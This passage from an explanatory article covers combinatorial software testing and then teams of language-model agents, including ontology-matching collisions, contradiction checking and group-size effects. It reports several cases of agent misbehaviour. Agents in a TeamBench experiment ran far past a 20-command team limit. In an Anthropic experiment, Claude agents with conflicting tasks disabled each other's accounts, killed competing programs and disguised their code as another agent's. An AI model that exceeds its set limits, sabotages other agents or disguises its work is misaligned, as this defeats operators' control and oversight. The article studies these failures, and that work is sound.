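|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

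Testing every pair of settings would therefore miss 3% of the failures in medical devices but 47% of those in the collision-avoidance software. Researchers had inserted the errors in the collision-avoidance software on purpose, while the others occurred naturally. Among 3,045 security flaws that let attackers shut down a service, one setting was enough to trigger 93%, and none needed more than three.

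Later collections of failures follow the same pattern. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) adds data from databases, web servers and operating systems, and reports no failure that took a combination of more than six settings to trigger. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports.

One reason may be that few decisions in a program depend on many variables. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two, though one depended on 19. The failure reports also have limits. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count the settings involved. For the browser and server, researchers counted every condition that might matter, so some of the failures attributed to six settings may need fewer. Failures that need a rare combination of many settings may also never occur in use, and so never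 be reported.

Testing larger combinations takes fewer tests than you might expect, because each test covers many combinations at once. A program with 34 on-off switches has about 17 billion possible configurations, but 33 well-chosen tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches. With three switches, four tests cover every combination for any two: one with all the switches off, and one for each way to have exactly two on. These tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are on.

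The limit of six settings doesn't apply to robots, since a ring of ten robots can deadlock only when all ten are present. Kuhn and colleagues caution that testing combinations of settings may work less well for software whose behavior depends on the order of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed when a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes.

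## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model choose its actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Teams of these agents often divide a job so that no agent sees all of it. Checking one or two agents then covers only part of the work. Heng, of the company Tote AI, ran several experiments on what such checks miss. All the agents described here used the language model gpt-6-sol.

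### Matching vocabularies

An **ontology** is a structured vocabulary for a subject, with a term for each kind of thing and rules about how the kinds relate. Two databases of academic conferences may use different ontologies, one with the term "Author" and the other with "Writer". Matching software compares two ontologies at a time and links terms that seem to mean the same thing.

Suppose ontology A has separate terms for "Author" and "Author of paper", ontology B has "Writer", and ontology C has "Contributor". The software creates three links:

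- "Author" in A means the same as "Writer" in B.
- "Writer" in B means the same as "Contributor" in C.
- "Contributor" in C means the same as "Author of paper" in A.

If all three links are right, "Author" and "Author of paper" mean the same thing, although ontology A treats them as different. This is an **identity collision**, a chain of links that equates two terms from one ontology. Each pair of ontologies here has a single plausible link, so no pairwise check can find the collision. Finding it requires following the links around the loop, as with the error in converting the beam's length.

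Heng looked for collisions in public results from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, which compares matching programs. In its conference task, each program matches seven ontologies in pairs, 21 in all, and the links form a network. Of 45 networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained a collision that no pairwise check could find. In 2025, the networks of five of the seven programs also contained such a collision, and all five equated "Author" with "Author of paper" in the same ontology.

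A collision suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because an ontology may have two terms for one thing. Heng therefore compared the 2025 links with a list of correct answers compiled by experts. The list lacked 41.7% of the links in colliding chains and 27.0% of the other links. This suggests that the colliding chains contain more errors, but the list is incomplete, so some of the links missing from it may be right.

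Checking three ontologies at a time would have caught 78% of the 2025 collisions. To test larger checks, Heng planted 600 errors in networks of "same" and "different" links. Checking every loop of up to three links caught 18% of the errors, and checking every loop of up to six caught 66%. Setting values along a tree and then testing each leftover link caught all 600. In an average error-free network, this method took about four comparisons, while checking loops of up to six links took about 15.

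These networks came from matching programs, not from teams of language-model agents. For an experiment with agents, Heng took 40 sets of proposed links that contained a hidden collision, and 20 that did not. The agents had to decide which links to keep. In one arrangement, a single agent saw all the links. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies without seeing the rest, and Heng merged their decisions:

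| Arrangement | Sets with a collision left | Average accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees all the links | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| One agent per pair, no further check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| One agent per pair, then a pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| One agent per pair, then a check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when the agents keep most of the correct links and few wrong ones.

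The pairwise check never raised a warning. The network check found all nine collisions and raised no false alarms on the 20 sets without one. But its repairs removed 47 links, when removing one well-chosen link per collision would have been enough, because the software reported each colliding chain to every agent responsible for a link in it, and each agent dropped its own link. The average score fell by only 0.022, but all of that loss came from nine sets, which lost about 0.1 each.

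In 9 of the 40 sets, agents working on separate pairs failed to remove a collision that was already in the proposed links. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from 12% to 38%. Heng chose only sets with such a collision, so the rate does not estimate how often agents' merged work contains collisions in general.

### Contradictory claims

The same problem can arise with ordinary sentences when a language model writes a report from many documents. Suppose an office has two floors. One document states that Ann and Bob work on different floors, another that Bob and Cory do, and a third that Ann and Cory do. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

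He and colleagues prove that larger versions exist. Suppose four people are in a three-floor building, and six claims, one for each pair, place the two people in that pair on different floors. The six claims conflict in the same way as the four users with three radio channels. Any five of them are consistent, because the two people in the missing claim can share a floor.

The QXR method uses a language model to check whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If the model classifies the set as inconsistent, QXR uses QuickXplain to find a minimal group of conflicting claims. It then removes a small number of claims to break the conflicts found so far, and repeats the process until the model classifies the remaining claims as consistent.

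He and colleagues compared QXR with a single request to the same model for the largest consistent subset. They used three collections of claims, two built from fact-checking datasets (VitaminC and FEVER) and one from search results with conflicting answers (RAMDocs):

| Collection | Claims per set | F1, single request | F1, QXR | Models that did better with QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 24 to 32 | 0.611 to 0.954 | 0.960 to 0.981 | 7 of 7 |
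| FEVER | 20 to 62 | 0.865 to 0.989 | 0.962 to 0.985 | 6 of 7 |
| RAMDocs | 30 | 0.724 to 0.882 | 0.815 to 0.920 | 4 of 5 |

The ranges cover the different models. With a single request, models tended to discard too many claims. On VitaminC, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 97% when it used QXR. On FEVER, the same model did slightly better with a single request than with QXR.

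He and colleagues didn't test a pairwise method, so these results don't show that QXR beats pairwise comparison. Every contradiction they planted in the VitaminC sets was between two claims, so comparing pairs could have found them all if the model judged each pair correctly. That would have taken 435 comparisons for a set of 30 claims and 4,950 for a set of 100. No one has measured how often real documents contain contradictions that appear only when three or more claims are considered together.

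QXR also relies on the model's judgment at every step. If the model misclassifies an inconsistent set as consistent, the method stops without resolving the contradiction. Even when removing a claim makes the set consistent, the remaining claims may be false, because the removed claim may have been the correct one.

### A shared limit on commands

A team can also break a rule that no single agent is responsible for. Heng tested this with a task from TeamBench, a set of problems for teams of agents with different permissions. A Planner writes the plan, an Executor runs commands, and a Verifier checks the work. Together they may run up to 20 commands.

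Heng ran each arrangement five times:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Separate quotas of 14 for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands, with a median of 70, against a limit of 20. When teams could see the total, the median fell to 29, which was still over the limit. When the software enforced the limit, every team ran exactly 20 commands and had between one and 32 attempts refused.

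This failure can happen with only two agents, whereas the conflict between agents who each need 40 of 100 units requires three. Heng gives the example of an unspent budget of 10 units. If two agents each see 10 units available and each spend 6, they overspend by 2. A pairwise check of their planned spending would reveal the problem, so the experiment shows the weakness of agents checking only their own actions, not of pairwise checks. Quotas work because they replace the shared limit with a separate, enforceable limit for each agent.

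The software must also count the commands themselves. In an earlier round of 27 runs, it counted entries in an internal record instead and had no effect on the results. A later audit found that teams had run between 22 and 67 commands.

### What five runs can establish

Five runs per arrangement are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the largest differences. If enforcement had no effect, and five of the ten runs with and without it were bound to go over the limit, the chance that all five would come from the ordinary team is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. For the comparison between seeing the total and enforcing the limit, the corresponding chance is 1 in 42, or about 2.4%.

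But five runs give only a rough idea of how often teams overspend. A team that overspends 55% of the time would still overspend in all five runs about one time in 20. The difference between five overspending runs and four is too small to show whether seeing the total makes a team less likely to break the limit, even though seeing it greatly reduced the number of commands.

The zero under enforcement follows from how the software works, so more runs would not make it more certain. The runs were needed to test whether teams could still do the task with 20 commands. Their average score was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams, but with five runs each, a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but Heng had also dropped a sign-off requirement that applied to the enforced teams, so the quotas may not explain the difference.

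All these runs used the same task and language model. They show that a team can overspend even when its agents can see the total, but not how common this is among other teams.

### Three agents and three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which checking the agents' goals in pairs would have been enough to find the conflict. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a Python program on a shared machine. They told one copy to move the program to Rust, another to TypeScript and the third to Go. The agents didn't know about each other at first.

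The three agents were changing the same program, and any two of their instructions conflicted. Someone could have found a conflict before they started work by comparing just two of the instructions. The team has three minimal conflict groups, one for each pair, whereas Ann, Bob and Cory's meeting has only one, which includes all three people.

The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. In most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end at all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

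Comparing the instructions would have revealed the conflict, but not how an episode would end. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. The losing agents then gave up their original goals, which had been incompatible from the start. Every episode had three agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether two agents would have fought less.

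### Larger groups with a shared goal

Agents can also behave differently in larger groups even when their goals don't conflict. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember their recent rounds, and over time the group usually settles on one word.

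Either word would serve everyone equally well, so the agents are compatible both in pairs and as a whole group. But the word a group settles on can depend on its size. When the choice was between "straight" and "gay", single agents using the Llama 3.1 model leaned toward "straight", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Predicting the larger groups' choice from a test with two agents would have given the wrong word.

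Flint and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to chance. A few early choices can give either word a lead that quickly spreads through a small group. These accidents matter less in a large group, where a small tendency in how agents respond to their past rounds has time to build up. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two for one pair of words with Llama, but about 10,000 for another pair with Qwen. To simulate groups this large, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

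Larger teams can also find it harder to reach a shared goal. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 kinds of problem among teams of 2 to 100 agents, who had to exchange information until every agent had the right answer. With the GPT-OSS-120B model, teams of two lost between 15% and 49% of the success rate of a single agent given all the data, depending on the kind of problem. On the two harder kinds, teams of 50 lost between 80% and 100%. Some agents collected enough information but failed to combine it correctly.

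*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports a similar decline in a game where players see only how the group as a whole is doing. Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, but the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, but no language-model agents, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players who had to coordinate.

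In another experiment by Anthropic, teams of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game together. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the final program. The decline was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

### Comparing pairs with larger groups

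Experiments that directly compare pairs of language-model agents with larger groups are hard to find. Flint and colleagues observe that most studies compare a group of one fixed size with a single agent. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classify 262 papers on validating AI agents and argue that testing components and a limited set of interactions is not enough, because failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools and other agents work together.

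Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*. They changed the size of meetings without changing how often any two agents met. Five agents can form ten different trios, and if every trio meets twice, each pair meets six times. Each pair also meets six times if all five agents meet together six times. Both schedules therefore produce the same record of who met whom and how often.

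The agents argued for or against a proposal, read the arguments of everyone in the meeting, and then gave their own views. A sixth agent joined some other meetings, which stayed the same. Across six small language models and 14 topics, replacing the meetings of three with meetings of five typically changed the group's support for the proposal by about 4.4 percentage points. On average, it moved support 1.7 points toward the view that most of the five had started with. Changing who met together while keeping the meetings at three had a smaller effect, about 2.6 points, with no consistent direction.

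Some of this effect can come from influences between pairs. Suppose an agent's leaning is a number, with 0 meaning a 50% chance of support, 2 meaning 88% and 4 meaning 98%. If the other agents' arguments bring it to 0 in one meeting and 4 in another, its average chance of support is 74%. Averaging the leanings first gives 2, which wrongly predicts 88%. Gu and colleagues found that adding up pairwise influences separately for each meeting explained as much as 76% of the effect of rearranging the trios, depending on the model. The record of contacts alone predicted no effect. But for two of the six models, none of their pairwise rules could predict the effect of larger meetings.

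*DPBench* (2026) tests language models on a version of the warehouse deadlock. Agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both nearby forks to eat. They deadlock if every agent picks up one fork and waits for the other. When agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash had to act at the same time, they deadlocked in 90% of runs with five agents but only 10% with ten. A larger group can therefore be safer, because its agents are less likely to all hold exactly one fork at once. Telling the agents to take the forks in a fixed order prevented nearly all deadlocks.

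In other tasks, most conflicts are between two agents. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, had teams of two to six simulated robots choose targets on a grid, with one target for each robot. Across seven language models, the robots had 8,511 conflicts, 82% of which involved only two robots. In 98% of the conflicts, robots had chosen the same target. A pairwise check would find all of these same-target conflicts, because when three robots choose the same target, any two of them also conflict.

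The robots then had to settle each conflict without talking, by separately naming the robot that should get the target. Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues don't give separate figures for conflicts among three or more robots, so it is unclear whether agreement becomes harder as more robots compete for a target.
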